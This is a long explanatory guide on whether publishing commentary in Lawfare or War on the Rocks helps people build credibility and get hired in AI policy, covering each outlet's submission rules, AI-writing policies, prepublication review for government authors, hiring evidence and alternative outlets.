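# Publishing in Lawfare and War on the Rocks to build credibility in AI policy

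## Who recommends publishing in these outlets, and what is it meant to achieve?

Lawfare and War on the Rocks are American online publications on national security. Both run commentary articles, which are short signed pieces of analysis or argument for policy readers, usually 800 to 3,000 words long. Career advice tends to call all of these op-eds, though strictly speaking, an op-ed argues for a single opinion. People who hope to work in AI policy, particularly in Washington, DC, often hear that they should publish an article in one of them so that employers and officials who have never met them can see what they know and how they write.

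In *Working at a (DC) policy think tank*, Locke_USA (2021) suggests both Lawfare and War on the Rocks to "more senior researchers (e.g. PhDs)" but tells recent graduates to do something else. The outlets are also hard to get into. War on the Rocks' *Editorial Guidelines for Pitching and Submitting* put the rejection rate at about 95% and rule out students who lack other relevant experience.

### The two outlets

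Benjamin Wittes, a former Washington Post editorial writer, and two law professors, Jack Goldsmith of Harvard and Robert Chesney of the University of Texas at Austin, started Lawfare as a blog on September 1, 2010. According to Small Wars Journal's short profile, *Lawfare*, Goldsmith had headed the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel under George W. Bush, and Chesney had served on a detention-policy task force under Barack Obama. In *Lawfare Turns Ten* (2020), Wittes recalled that the three expected a personal blog for their shorter, news-driven writing. By the site's fifteenth birthday, he wrote in *The Situation* (2025), more than 20 people were attending the Monday editorial meeting, and the subjects had spread from counterterrorism law to technology policy and undersea cables.

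Lawfare is now a non-profit whose contributors include current and former officials, journalists, practising lawyers and academics. It also has a separate programme for student contributors, which was inviting students to join for the 2026–2027 academic year. The editors say they write for policymakers and practitioners but try to stay readable for everyone else. That matches the early audience described in Harvard Law School's *All's Fair in Lawfare*, which appeared a little over a year after the launch and called the blog required reading for judges, reporters, scholars and civil-liberties campaigners, as well as for congressional, military and intelligence staff. Wittes counted 6.2 million visits to the site in roughly the first eight months of 2020, but it is unclear how many of those were by officials.

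War on the Rocks is the more military of the two. Ryan Evans, who had worked in Afghanistan as a civilian with a US Army programme, founded it as a podcast in 2013, according to Harshaw's *Read This If You Want to Sound Smart on National Security*. Nieman Lab, which covers the news business, dates its turning point to late that year, when General Martin Dempsey, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, asked to give his first podcast interview there. Dempsey thought it was the best way to reach the military's rank and file. The site now covers strategy, defence and foreign affairs. Metamorphic Media, a private company, owns it. War on the Rocks' *About* page names "experience" as its one guiding principle and describes contributors who have commanded ships, bargained with militias and negotiated treaties, alongside scholars who study war.

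The editors say their readers range from "grunts to admirals" and include cabinet secretaries, civil servants, graduate students and professors. On its *Advertising* page, War on the Rocks claims up to 100,000 listeners per podcast episode and thousands of newsletter readers. That page exists to sell advertising, and the size of a podcast audience is a poor guide to how many people will read a guest article.

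AI is a growing part of the work at both Lawfare and War on the Rocks. In July 2026, Lawfare advertised for an associate editor for its new AI Research Program. *Come Work With Us* (McBrien, 2026) divides the program into six areas. Four cover what AI means for national security, the economy, the law and democracy, and the other two cover AI regulation and AI safety, including the risk of catastrophe.

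A second advertisement, *Program Assistant, Artificial Intelligence* (McBrien, 2026), followed in August. It describes about ten commissioned papers a year, two visiting fellows in residence at any time, three or four invitation-only workshops a year, and briefings on AI for federal and state legislators and their staff. There is also a podcast, Scaling Laws. Lawfare commissions or hosts most of this work. The July post probably matters more for an outside author, because the new editor's duties include reviewing AI submissions and soliciting articles where coverage has gaps. It is harder to say how many AI articles result. Lawfare published more than 1,000 items in 2025, but that total covers every subject and includes podcasts, videos, research papers and primary documents as well as articles.

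War on the Rocks splits AI policy between two desks. According to its *Writer portal*, the main desk covers military affairs and statecraft, while a sister publication, Cogs of War, covers technology, industry and finance. In an undated job advertisement, War on the Rocks also sought an executive editor for a section on military AI, with its own podcast and at least one sponsor.

### What a published article is supposed to do

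A byline, the author's name on a published article, can be surprisingly hard to get early in a policy career. At some think tanks (organisations that research policy and try to influence it from outside government), interns and research assistants mainly ghostwrite for senior scholars. Locke_USA warns that this makes it much harder for them to build a reputation or a portfolio. Writing an article for an outside publication is one way around this.

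Both of the Lawfare vacancies above suited recent graduates and required a writing sample of no more than 1,500 words, though neither required published work. A short commentary article would fit that limit without cuts, and its author could attach it to many applications.

Employers cannot observe judgement or clear thinking directly, so they look for signals, which are observable things that are harder to obtain for people who lack those qualities. In *FAQs and General Advice on AI Policy*, Brundage describes educational credentials as signals of grit and skill, but adds that no formal credential would assure him that someone would add value. He gives a lot of weight to a person's written output instead.

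The combined reasoning is roughly that an editor who knows the field reads a stranger's article and judges it good enough to publish, and an employer who trusts the outlet can rely on that judgement. Wittes recalls a friend telling him that Lawfare's value came from speaking as a "voice of authority", and an author who appears there presumably gains a little of that authority.

How much an employer learns from a byline depends on what the editor was selecting for. War on the Rocks wants authors with personal experience of their subject, and the kinds it recognises most easily are military service, a government career and peer-reviewed publications. An employer can find all of those on a résumé, so a former officer's byline mostly adds evidence about their writing. An employer would learn far more from the byline of a newcomer with a thin résumé, but such newcomers are the least likely to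 be published there.

The article is also meant to show that its author can write for policy readers, which is a different skill from writing for academics. Locke_USA tells applicants to avoid submitting a journal article or academic paper unless they have nothing else. A published piece is imperfect evidence of this skill because editors will have worked on it. War on the Rocks often sends articles to subject experts for review and returns drafts to authors with edits and comments, and an employer cannot tell from the final version who fixed what. Applicants can also get help with an unpublished sample, which may be why some think tanks set a timed writing test.

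Finally, an article gives strangers a reason to get in touch. According to Locke_USA, think tank researchers past entry level can establish their expertise with a few good policy papers and reach a wider audience with op-eds drawn from them, after which journalists may start asking for quotes. Duck of Minerva's *Long-form Writing for Policy Audiences* (2017), a blog post by an academic who had written for several think tanks, offers some first-hand support. The academic recalls that most invitations to write for think tanks came because the think tank already knew their work or because they knew people there. This is one person's recollection, from an academic career already under way, and it doesn't separate the effect of the writing from that of the acquaintances.

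Personal acquaintances may well be the larger part of credibility in AI policy. People in Washington rely heavily on personal trust, and being well known there often means being known to a fairly small group of people who can vouch for someone directly. Ways to reach that group include publishing in a policy outlet, having good conversations at events, and contacting experts on a topic one is already researching. For someone who wants to be a congressional staffer, a public profile also carries some risk, because junior staff usually work on an agenda that someone else has set and need to earn trust on it first.

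### What the guides recommend, and to whom

In a guide for people in the effective altruism movement, which tries to use evidence to do as much good as possible, Locke_USA writes that more senior researchers "should consider" trying for a relatively well-known blog or outlet, such as War on the Rocks or Lawfare for those interested in national security. The guide draws on several years of policy work in Washington and conversations with dozens of people. The suggestion takes up one sentence of this long guide, in a passage on writing samples, which Locke_USA considers worth a significant investment of time. Locke_USA thinks the best sample resembles the work the applicant would do in the job, and gives the example of a recent graduate who spent a long time on a short piece that showed off research, data analysis and writing. Locke_USA adds that it helps to produce such a piece as part of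 a class.

The division makes sense. Someone finishing a PhD has plenty of writing to show, but nearly all of it is for other academics. A think tank is likely to doubt that they can write for a wider audience, and an article in Lawfare shows that they can. A recent graduate has little writing of any kind to show, and a good unpublished sample largely solves that problem.

Other early-career advice is similar. *Advice for undergraduates interested in US policy* recommends creating a high-quality policy writing sample and getting feedback on one's writing, ideally from non-academics. Horizon Launchpad, a newsletter for people entering policy work, suggests that Washington interns aim to finish with at least one solid writing sample. In December 2025 Emmy Ly, a former security engineer, wrote a guide for early-career engineers on the website of TechCongress, which works to bring technical expertise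 into Congress. Ly urges them to write rough memos and drafts "early and often" so that they learn faster and become fluent in the language of the field. Ly names neither outlet, and an engineer could follow the advice without publishing anything.

The two guides for doctoral students below mostly put less emphasis on publishing than Locke_USA's advice to PhDs does. *Pushing the Boundaries of Your PhD*, an American Political Science Association chapter by Gilbert, Gubitz and colleagues, says that writing for public-facing outlets can make a candidate attractive for teaching jobs at military academies and staff colleges. For think tanks and government, it recommends policy coursework, training in research methods, internships, and a dissertation with policy implications at its centre. It also cautions that some policy employers, especially in national security, limit what staff can publish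 externally and require special approval.

The other guide appeared in War on the Rocks. *Getting Involved in Policy* (Andrews, Lissner and colleagues, 2015) lists eight seminars, workshops and summer programmes for graduate students and thirteen sources of research funding. A few of the programmes lead to written work, such as a research paper in a think tank's journal, but the guide includes no advice to publish commentary. The five writers were themselves publishing commentary, and four were still PhD candidates. Under the current rules they would need relevant experience from outside academia, which at least two of them had.

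*Career Advice for Policy Researchers* (Shaikh, 2025) is for people who work at think tanks or want to. Shaikh, a defence analyst at the research organisation RAND, says that the best policy researchers write a lot, and lists short commentaries, two-page summaries and briefing slides as ways to draw attention to a longer report. The report is the main product, and the commentary brings its findings to people who will never read it. Shaikh doesn't recommend either outlet, and passes on a warning not to confuse visibility with usefulness.

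*The US AI policy landscape*, from the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, is the guide most directly about AI. It advises people early in their careers to put networks, skills and credibility ahead of finding a job with AI in the title. It does not tell them to publish in either outlet, and refers them to another site, Emerging Tech Policy Careers, for detailed guides to think tanks and other institutions. It lists the chance to contribute to publications as one of several things to weigh when judging how strong a credential a job would be. It therefore treats publishing as something a job makes possible, whereas someone hoping to get hired through an article in Lawfare would need to publish first.

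## What do the two outlets accept, and how does an author get in?

Authors who don't yet have a policy job probably have a better chance at Lawfare. War on the Rocks wants authors who have worked on their subject, and it turns most students away. Lawfare's published rules are mainly about the article rather than the author, and it runs a programme for graduate students. However, an outsider may struggle to find where to send a draft.

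### War on the Rocks

War on the Rocks considers soldiers, career officials and published scholars, but a government internship doesn't count as qualifying experience. It also considers people who have spent considerable time abroad working on or studying a relevant issue, especially in a war zone, for instance with an aid group or as a journalist.

The rule on students allows a PhD candidate who used to be an army engineer to pitch, but not one who went straight from college to graduate school. Peer-reviewed articles count in a professor's favour but don't seem to exempt a PhD candidate from the rule. The rule therefore shuts out many young AI researchers, who often have publications but little other experience.

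An author starts by sending a pitch of at most 200 words through the War on the Rocks online portal. The pitch should give the main argument and explain how the author's experience qualifies them to make it. Authors must send it themselves, as the editors refuse pitches from public relations firms. The editors aim to respond within three days and invite authors who have heard nothing by then to send a reminder through the portal. They no longer take pitches by email, but the Miller Center's *Op-Ed contacts* (2026), a list for scholars, still gave the old email address in July.

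If the editors like the pitch, they ask for a full draft of 800 to 2,500 words, which the author uploads as a Word file. Expert review and editing can take anywhere from a day to more than a week, and the editors sometimes decline a draft even after working on it. If they go ahead, the author revises the edited draft in the same file, with changes tracked.

The editors want a style close to an op-ed. The first sentence or two should catch the reader's attention, and the argument should follow in the first or second paragraph. The conclusion should recommend something. Authors may write in the first person and are encouraged to mention early on what they did in government or on deployment. Facts need hyperlinks to sources. Acronyms and bulleted lists can get a submission rejected. The editors also don't want articles based on survey experiments, which excludes a fair amount of political science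 research.

Authors can't submit the same article elsewhere at the same time. An author who gets tired of waiting must formally withdraw it before trying another outlet, and the editors stop working with authors who publish elsewhere without telling them. War on the Rocks lists alternatives for rejected articles in *Other Outlets For Your Writing*.

Many articles on military AI belong at Cogs of War, which War on the Rocks runs in partnership with the contractor Booz Allen Hamilton. War on the Rocks' *Contribute to Cogs of War* invites submissions from technologists, investors, policymakers, civil servants, servicemembers and analysts. An engineer at a start-up would fit that list more easily than the main desk's. Articles run 1,500 to 2,000 words, and the pitch must also explain why the topic matters now. Review can take several weeks.

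### What the 95% rejection rate means for one author

Oprea and Hodges (2021), in *Writing and Editing on the Rocks*, put the rejection rate at 85% for War on the Rocks and the Texas National Security Review, a journal they also edited. A rise from 85% to the current rate of about 95% would mean the acceptance rate fell by two-thirds. Some of that drop may come from a change in counting, because the 2021 figure covers submissions to two publications and the current one includes pitches.

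If each pitch had an independent 5% chance of acceptance, the chance of at least one acceptance in *n* pitches would be 1 − 0.95ⁿ, or 49% for 13 pitches and 51% for 14. At the 2021 rate, five pitches would have given slightly better than even odds.

That flat rate is an average, though, and authors who follow the guidelines do better. The editors reject 95 of every 100 pitches and blame most of those rejections on people who didn't follow the guidelines. "Most" of 95 is at least 48. If all the accepted pitches followed the guidelines, five of the remaining 52 succeeded, a chance of almost 10% each. At that rate, an author has about even odds of at least one acceptance after seven pitches. If ignored guidelines account for three-quarters of rejections, the chance for everyone else is about 17%.

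These figures are averages over people with very different backgrounds. A former officer writing about something they ran probably does much better than 10%. A student with no other experience has almost no chance, even if they follow every other guideline, because they don't meet the one on eligibility.

An author rejected for lack of experience should expect the same answer to another pitch, because the same small group of editors will see the same background. Trying again makes more sense if the problem was the topic or a muddled argument, and the editors do invite rejected authors to pitch something new.

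However, the portal's 95% rejection rate covers only pitches, and some authors whose pitches succeed will still have their drafts declined. If that reading is right, fewer than 5% of pitches end in a published article.

### Lawfare

According to Lawfare's *Editorial Guidelines*, most articles run from 1,500 to 3,000 words and center on legal or policy analysis, observation or explanation. They should treat opposing views fairly and put accuracy ahead of winning the argument. Many cover current events, but an author can also write about an emerging area of law or policy that deserves more attention. The editors say "we almost never run op-eds or articles with an op-ed tone", which conflicts with the advice to place an op-ed there.

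They also discourage sentences that tell Congress it must act on a niche issue the author cares about. An article can presumably still say what Congress should do, as long as the analysis supports it and the article has presented the case against it. As at War on the Rocks, authors cite sources with hyperlinks and start with an engaging opening. Lawyers also have to leave out most legal Latin.

Authors keep the copyright but give Lawfare the exclusive right to publish the piece for 90 days. After that they can republish it anywhere, with credit and a link to the original. During the 90 days, posting the full text on a personal blog would count as publishing it, but attaching the article to a job application probably wouldn't.

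Lawfare's guidelines don't include a submissions address or a format for pitches, and its About page lists contact addresses only for press inquiries and questions about donations. Its July job advertisement shows that it does receive submissions, so an outside author's best option is probably to write to an editor who covers the subject or ask an existing contributor for an introduction. People who already know someone at Lawfare therefore have an advantage. The guidelines don't give a rejection rate.

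Students have a clearer route through the Student Contributor Program. Lawfare (2024) opened the programme to second- and third-year law students and those taking advanced law degrees. It would also consider graduate students in other relevant fields, which could include AI policy. First-year law students were not eligible, and it seems undergraduates were not either. Lawfare (2025) kept the same eligibility rules. Both calls for applications had mid-September deadlines, so anyone who missed the 2026–2027 round may have to wait until next autumn.

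Participants can write about news events, help a regular contributor with research or co-author with them, or pitch their own ideas. There is no minimum time commitment. Students who write, co-author or provide substantial research for at least two articles can be listed on the site as Student Contributors.

The programme tells students not to submit opinion pieces and refers them to Lawfare's *Successful Student Online Legal Writing*, by a law professor who taught a workshop at Harvard for students who wanted to write for the site. The professor argues that few people want to read a student's opinions unless the student is a recognised expert or has credibility from elsewhere, but that readers may well want a clear explanation of a new case or regulation. The professor imagines these readers as, for example, a senior government or company lawyer who needs to get up to speed quickly, or a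 journalist who needs the legal background to a story.

The easiest article for a student, on this view, is an explainer on a case, statute or regulation. A student can also collect and analyse documents that nobody has put side by side, or cover one narrow subject long enough to be useful when that subject makes the news. In AI policy, they might follow every state law on chatbots, or compare what several agencies require when they buy AI systems. Someone without inside experience can do this work well because most of the evidence is public.

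Lawfare publishes students. Of 20 contributors whose biographies appeared together on its site in 2026, four were law students, including one who was also an Army lawyer. Another contributor was Lawfare's editorial intern. The others included professors, a state senator, an OpenAI product manager and the policy lead of an AI safety advocacy group. This sample is small and haphazard, and it doesn't show how many students Lawfare turned down.

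### Using AI to write the article

Lawfare allows much more use of AI than War on the Rocks does. It rejects articles written primarily by AI, but authors can use AI for research and drafting help without disclosing it. An author who cites AI output as a source, such as an AI analysis of a large dataset, must disclose it, describe the method and explain why using AI was appropriate.

Using AI to write has become the most common reason War on the Rocks rejects articles. The editors say they reject at least two a day for it, and they run every submission through a detector they built. As of August 2026, their main guidelines allowed AI only for proofreading and specifically banned Grammarly's AI writing assistant. The guidelines listed a fuller AI policy as "forthcoming".

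By October, the Cogs of War page had a stricter rule, which may be part of that fuller policy. The rule bans using AI for any writing, including correcting grammar, expanding notes into prose and translating into English. The editors check hard cases with Pangram, a commercial detector, and say they would rather have good ideas in clumsy English than anything written or edited with AI. It is unclear whether the ban now covers the main desk too, but an author would be wise to assume it does, because both desks use the same portal and a detector built in-house.

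An author could draft an article with some help from AI, as Lawfare's rules allow, and then find that War on the Rocks won't consider it.

### One idea written for each outlet

The following example is invented, including the people, the tool and the numbers. A former Army logistics officer ran a trial of an AI tool that plans supply convoys, and wants to write about it. The pitch to War on the Rocks might read:

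> In an exercise last spring, an artificial intelligence planning tool routed my battalion's fuel trucks over a bridge that could not hold them. Only one lieutenant, who had driven the route that morning, objected. The rest of us had already agreed to the plan. The Army should make logistics staffs sketch their own supply plan before they look at the software's. I ran my brigade's six-week trial of the tool. It was fast and usually right, but officers who saw its plan first caught 3 of the 11 serious errors, while officers who had sketched a plan beforehand caught 8. More units will get these tools next year, and my training covered how to operate the software but almost nothing about when to doubt it. I would show what an extra half hour of planning looks like and which course should teach it. I was an Army logistics officer for nine years, with two deployments, and left the service in June.

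The pitch has a single argument, and the author is one of the few people who could make it. It spells out "artificial intelligence" because the editors dislike acronyms. It should go to the main desk because it is about how a military staff works. If the officer wanted to argue that the Army buys such tools badly, Cogs of War would be the better choice.

For Lawfare, the officer would need to start from a different question, such as what a commander has to check before acting on a plan that software wrote. The article might open like this:

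> A commander who approves a supply plan is responsible for it, whoever or whatever drafted it. What the commander should check before approving it is less clear. The military has rules for testing software and rules for human control of weapons, and a program that routes fuel trucks doesn't fit neatly under either. Requiring officers to draft their own plan first might catch more errors, but it would use up some of the time the software saves, and in a fast-moving war that time could matter more.

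Most of the evidence would now be public documents, such as the department's policies, test reports and contracts. The officer would have to check whether the gap described in that opening exists. The trial might get one paragraph, with a warning that it involved a single brigade and only 11 errors. The bridge could stay as an illustration.

The officer would also have to take the case against the proposal seriously, perhaps by asking when a slower plan is worse than a flawed one. The article could still end by favouring the extra half hour of planning, but it would take longer to write, and a co-author who knows procurement law would help.

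### Authors who work, or used to work, for the government

The officer can't send that pitch yet. Many current and former government employees, and others who hold or once held security clearances, must submit their writing for prepublication review, in which an agency checks it for protected information. The Department of Defense checks for classified and export-controlled information, among other things, and export controls could affect a technical article about AI even if nothing in it is secret.

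The Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, set out its recent rules for private writing in a memo, *Prepublication and Security Review of Privately Written Works* (2024). The memo was due to expire in November 2025, but the department's list of current policies, *DoW Issuances*, gave a new expiry date of November 8, 2026, which has now passed. Authors should ask the review office whether the department has extended or replaced the memo before they rely on its details. The memo's expiry would not release anyone from a signed non-disclosure agreement.

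The memo requires review if a text contains official department information and relates to national security, or if a non-disclosure agreement requires it. This applies to current and former staff, and to blog posts and book reviews as well as articles. The invented officer's trial results would almost certainly need review. A former officer who writes about AI regulation using only public sources might not need it, unless a non-disclosure agreement requires it.

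Current staff mostly submit to the part of the department where they work. Former staff can submit to their last workplace or to the Defense Office of Prepublication and Security Review. The Department of War's *Publication Security Review* (2021) says this office also reviews books and articles from people whose non-disclosure agreements require it because they hold or once held a clearance. An article should arrive at least 15 business days before publication, though a complicated one can take much longer to review. Authors can't treat silence as approval.

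The office can clear the text, clear it with required changes, add optional recommendations, or refuse clearance. An author who ignores the optional recommendations can still publish, but loses the department's promise not to take action if someone later finds protected information in the text.

These rules are hard to reconcile with editing, because the office wants the full and final text, and an article isn't final until the editors have finished with it. But waiting until then may be too late, since showing an editor the draft can itself be a disclosure. A Justice Department regulation, reproduced by CustomsMobile, requires authors to submit material covered by their non-disclosure agreements before they show it to a publisher or even a co-author. In *Write for Us*, War Room, the Army War College's online journal, tells military members and civilian defence staff to clear articles with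 their public affairs office before submitting them.

The Defense Department memo also requires separate review of abstracts that authors want to release early, and a pitch with trial results looks a lot like an abstract. The safest course for the officer is to clear the pitch or leave the results out of it, then clear the draft before sending it. If editing adds anything of substance, the officer would ask for another review. These reviews could easily add a month or two, which would be too long for an article tied to the news.

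Other agencies have their own rules. The Defense Intelligence Agency's *PrePublication Review* lists talking points, interviews and panel remarks among the material to review, so an author there may need permission to discuss an article as well as to publish it.

The Brennan Center, a legal research and advocacy institute, argues that many agencies require review of far too much and sometimes hold up work because it would embarrass officials. It says that without firm deadlines, authors can wait months or even years, and that some give up on the article or publish without permission. The Pentagon's memo partly addresses the complaint about delay by requiring senior staff to explain in writing why a review will take more than 120 business days, which is almost six months.

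Government authors usually add a disclaimer that the views are their own, not their employer's. War on the Rocks suggests one to authors who work for the government or the military, War Room requires one from defence staff, and the Pentagon's reviewers can make it a condition of clearance. Readers can see from the disclaimer that the article isn't official policy, but it may do little to protect an author whose superiors dislike the argument.

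Prepublication review doesn't offer that protection either, because the department's promise only covers protected information that its reviewers missed. Jacqueline Smith, the ombudsman of the military newspaper Stars and Stripes, was fired in April 2026 after the paper published her op-ed criticising the Defense Department. According to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker, a federal judge refused in October to reinstate her but allowed her lawsuit over the firing to go ahead. The case is weak evidence about the risk to an ordinary analyst or officer, because an ombudsman has an unusual job and the court hasn't yet decided whether the firing was unlawful.

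## Does a published article help its author get hired?

A published article probably helps a little, but nobody seems to have measured how much. Most of the evidence comes from employers describing what they look for and authors describing what worked for them. Job advertisements are firmer evidence because they list what applicants must submit.

### What employers and authors report

Miles Brundage, then at OpenAI, wrote in April 2024 that written output is "in some sense the currency of AI policy" and of careers in it. He managed a policy team, so his is an employer's view. But he meant everything from tweets and blog posts to journal papers, and he advises people not to put all their time into the most formal kinds. He adds that a lot of good policy work never carries its author's name. Employers know this, and applicants can describe such work when they apply.

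Christopher Parsons, a Canadian technology policy specialist, recalls in a post last updated in April 2026 that employers and supervisors knew his work from his blog before they met him, and says this helped him get sought-after academic positions. He had kept the blog for almost 20 years, so his experience is hard to compare with publishing one article. Like most career advice, his account is also limited because people who wrote for years and never got a policy job rarely write guides about it.

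The closest thing to a recent survey of employers is *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For* (Barnes, 2025), from 80,000 Hours. Barnes reports that people running AI safety organisations strongly emphasised doing work in public. Public work shows employers that an applicant can do the job and is proactive, energetic and reasonable. Barnes doesn't say how many of the 38 made this point or how many of them hire for policy roles. The examples, such as blogs, comments, videos and software projects, don't need an editor's approval.

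MATS, which trains AI safety researchers, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. According to MATS Research's *Any recommendation to the juniors on where/how to gain career capital*, having worked with a candidate, or hearing a trusted colleague endorse them, is much richer evidence than credentials, interviews "or even publications". Only a few of the interviews covered governance, where the main gap was experience inside government, which an article does little to fill.

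These two findings are compatible, because public work could get a stranger an interview and a reference could then decide who gets the job. But there is little other evidence to check them against. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of sources collected in April, found surprisingly little current public information about what AI governance employers want. The fullest post it found dates from 2023.

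### What applicants have to send in

Several employers ask for a writing sample, but few ask for a published one. CSET, a Georgetown University centre that studies AI and national security, asks applicants for a research fellowship for at least two pages. It prefers policy research that the applicant wrote alone, but accepts a class paper. The job pays $100,000 to $120,000 and requires a graduate degree or five years of experience, so even fairly senior applicants don't need a published article. A co-written article in Lawfare might fit the request less well than an unpublished solo paper.

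The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Policy Analyst* advertisement, which closed in June 2026, asked for a sample showing how the applicant had analysed a complex policy question. A Lawfare article would suit that well, but it would be less useful for an application to a congressional office. Gordon (2026), in *How to make the most of your summer in DC*, says that a policy brief or blog post is often needed to get into a think tank, but that a strong letter to a constituent is more useful than a ten-page research paper for someone who wants to work in Congress.

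Some jobs include writing op-eds. CNAS, a Washington think tank, lists publishing them in outside outlets among the duties in its advertisement *Research Assistant / Research Associate, Technology and National Security Program*. The initial application is only a cover letter and a résumé, although CNAS may ask for more later. An applicant who has published in War on the Rocks can list the article on their résumé as direct evidence that they can do part of the job.

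The Foundation for American Innovation's *Job Listing* (2025) comes closest to requiring published work. The think tank's ideal candidate for technology policy fellow had single-author publications in policy journals and national media, and had worked in the public sector.

Fellowships for people entering the field emphasize published writing less. Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) includes the call for the 2027 Horizon Fellowship, which places technology experts in government and think tanks. The call lists policy writing alongside coursework, work experience, research projects and self-study as ways to show expertise. Applicants answer written questions, and the later steps are interviews, reference checks and a short paid work test.

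### Authors who would have done well anyway

If published authors get hired more often than other applicants, the reason may be their experience rather than their articles. War on the Rocks chooses authors largely for experience that employers also value. This is a selection effect, meaning that the two groups differed before anyone published.

In an invented example, 1,000 people apply for policy jobs, and 200 of them have relevant experience. Employers hire 30% of the experienced applicants and 5% of the rest, whether or not they have been published. War on the Rocks has published 40 of the experienced applicants and 20 of the others. Of those 60 authors, 13 get jobs, or about 22%. Of the 940 unpublished applicants, 87 get jobs, or about 9%. The authors are more than twice as likely to get a job, even though being published had no effect on hiring.

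In this example, comparing experienced authors only with other experienced applicants would remove the difference. Real applicants also differ in ambition, writing ability and contacts, which are harder to measure and probably affect both publication and hiring. Lawfare gives less weight to an author's background in its guidelines, but its editors presumably pick people who analyse and write well, and employers want those people too.

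A better test would compare authors whose drafts were narrowly accepted with authors whose drafts were narrowly rejected, but this would require the editors' records. Researchers could also send employers matched applications, half of them listing a published article, though they would have to invent the applicants.

An article could still make a difference in some cases. An employer skimming résumés can recognise an outlet's name without opening the article. Someone who works in another field can use an article to show that they are serious about moving into AI policy, which Brundage gives as one good reason to write. Parsons recommends sending the article to employers, regulators and politicians who might care about it, and says that few people do.

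### Hiring methods that give a byline less weight

Todd Moss runs the Energy for Growth Hub, a nonprofit that works on energy poverty. In the Horizon Institute for Public Service's *How to shape policy from outside government*, he describes asking applicants three questions and reading the answers without seeing their names or CVs. He does this to reduce affinity bias, the tendency to favour people like oneself. Moss went to Tufts and admits that part of him would love to hire Tufts graduates.

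A byline can't help at that stage, though its author may benefit from having practiced thinking through a policy problem. It may not help much at later stages either. Moss looks for curious people who know they aren't experts yet, and has little interest in those who join think tanks "to pontificate about their expertise". Most of Moss's own policy work consists of one- or two-page memos, each for a particular person, and an article for a general audience is weak evidence that someone can write those.

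Work tests have a similar effect. GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Applied Track* describes a written application and a 20-minute automated reasoning test, then a paid remote work test for those who advance. For federal hiring, the U.S. Digital Service's *Written Assessments* suggests a test of no more than 90 minutes, which an agency can give before anyone reviews résumés. In Britain, many think tanks at a recruitment event used blind shortlisting, according to the Resolution Foundation's *Final Think Tank Ops Network 2024 Recruitment Info* (2024), but the event was for operations jobs.

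Employers have good reason to test applicants' writing themselves. Talent Market, a recruiter, describes a client that asked for writing samples and still hired someone who couldn't write well enough for the job. AI has presumably made samples less reliable. CNAS tells applicants not to use AI to generate or revise their application materials, but it would struggle to check whether they had. A War on the Rocks byline might be slightly better evidence than an unpublished sample, because the editors screen submissions for AI writing. But the employer would have to know about the screening, and an editor would still have worked on the text.

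### Publishing without an editor

ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast about China and technology, advises newcomers to skip the established outlets. Its early-career guide, *Policy*, calls writing online "the most surefire way to get your first job in policy". It says employers want to know how an applicant thinks and writes, and that single-author internet writing shows this most clearly.

The guide advises newcomers against trying Foreign Affairs instead. It says the magazine will probably reject the pitch, or else make the author's prose bland in exchange for a byline that nobody notices. Someone who likes a newsletter post can subscribe and read the next one. ChinaTalk estimates that a month of weekly posts on a narrow policy subject will bring in 100 subscribers from the field.

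ChinaTalk's complaint that mainstream policy outlets don't let authors go into enough technical or legal depth doesn't fit Lawfare, which runs 3,000-word legal analysis. The point about skill is a good one, though, because a newsletter shows how someone writes without an editor, and a year of regular posts shows persistence that a single article can't.

Anyone can start a newsletter, so an employer learns very little from the fact that an applicant has one without reading it, and an employer with hundreds of applications may not have time to do that. An article in a known outlet has at least been accepted by an editor. A newsletter is probably better evidence than an article for an employer who will read several posts closely or who already subscribes.

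An edited article may also matter more to people without formal credentials. Neil Chilson, who leads AI policy at the Abundance Institute, told Horizon Launchpad in May 2026 that people can now join the public debate without such credentials. He said credentials and experience still help people gain access once the debate turns into policy action.

ChinaTalk's evidence is mostly a list of people whose newsletters helped their careers, and it includes no one who wrote for a year and gave up. ChinaTalk does warn readers to discount all career advice heavily, including its own, because most people recommend whatever they did.

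In June 2024, Dean W. Ball and Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor and Lawfare editor, argued in Lawfare that Congress should pre-empt state AI safety laws. In 2025, Ball joined the Trump administration to work on AI at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. But when the article appeared, he already had a think tank job and was writing regularly about AI in his newsletter. The White House could have noticed him through the article, the think tank job or the newsletter, or hired him through people he knew.

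### Other edited outlets

Someone who wants an editor's approval but doesn't meet War on the Rocks' requirements can try Just Security, which covers law and national security and sets no experience requirement in its guidelines. Authors who don't know an editor there email a full draft instead of a pitch. This lets the editors judge a newcomer by the analysis, but the newcomer has to write the whole article before knowing whether they want it. Most articles run 1,200 to 2,500 words, and the editors aim to reply within five business days. Authors can use AI for research but must write the text themselves and disclose any substantial use of AI.

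The Modern War Institute at West Point takes pieces of 600 to 2,500 words about modern war. It particularly encourages people in uniform to write, but it also publishes scholars and "other specialists", which could include an AI researcher writing about the battlefield. It also regularly runs book reviews. A review is a sensible first article for someone without inside experience, as long as the reviewer argues with the book rather than just summarising it.

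Breaking Defense, a defence news site, publishes true op-eds, which Lawfare almost never runs. They must be under 1,200 words and say who should fix a problem and how. The site rejects submissions that involve any use of AI. It holds people who work in industry to a high standard, and it won't accept a piece by an AI company employee arguing that the Pentagon should buy more of the company's product. Authors who hear nothing for a week can submit elsewhere.

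These outlets are open to newcomers but may still be hard to get into, and their guidelines don't include rejection rates. Just Security and Breaking Defense require exclusive submissions, so an author probably can't post an article in a newsletter first and then submit it to them.

### Risks to a later career

An article stays online under its author's name, and a confident claim about what AI models can't do may look foolish within months. ChinaTalk suggests that authors say which conclusions they are less sure of.

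People who hope for a security clearance or a senior government post sometimes hear that they should keep a low profile online to keep their options open. An outlet's reputation can also be a problem. Lawfare's editor in chief, Benjamin Wittes, is a prominent critic of Donald Trump, and someone screening candidates for a Trump appointment might hold a Lawfare article against its author. Ball's didn't keep him out of the White House, but it argued for a policy that the administration came to favour.

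People usually reply that expert analysis is very different from provocation. ChinaTalk thinks that people who avoid personal attacks are extremely unlikely to lose a Senate confirmation over something they wrote. Its cautionary example is Neera Tanden, whose nomination to run the White House budget office failed in 2021 after she insulted senators on Twitter. It also points out that JD Vance is now vice president even though he wondered in 2016 whether Trump was America's Hitler.

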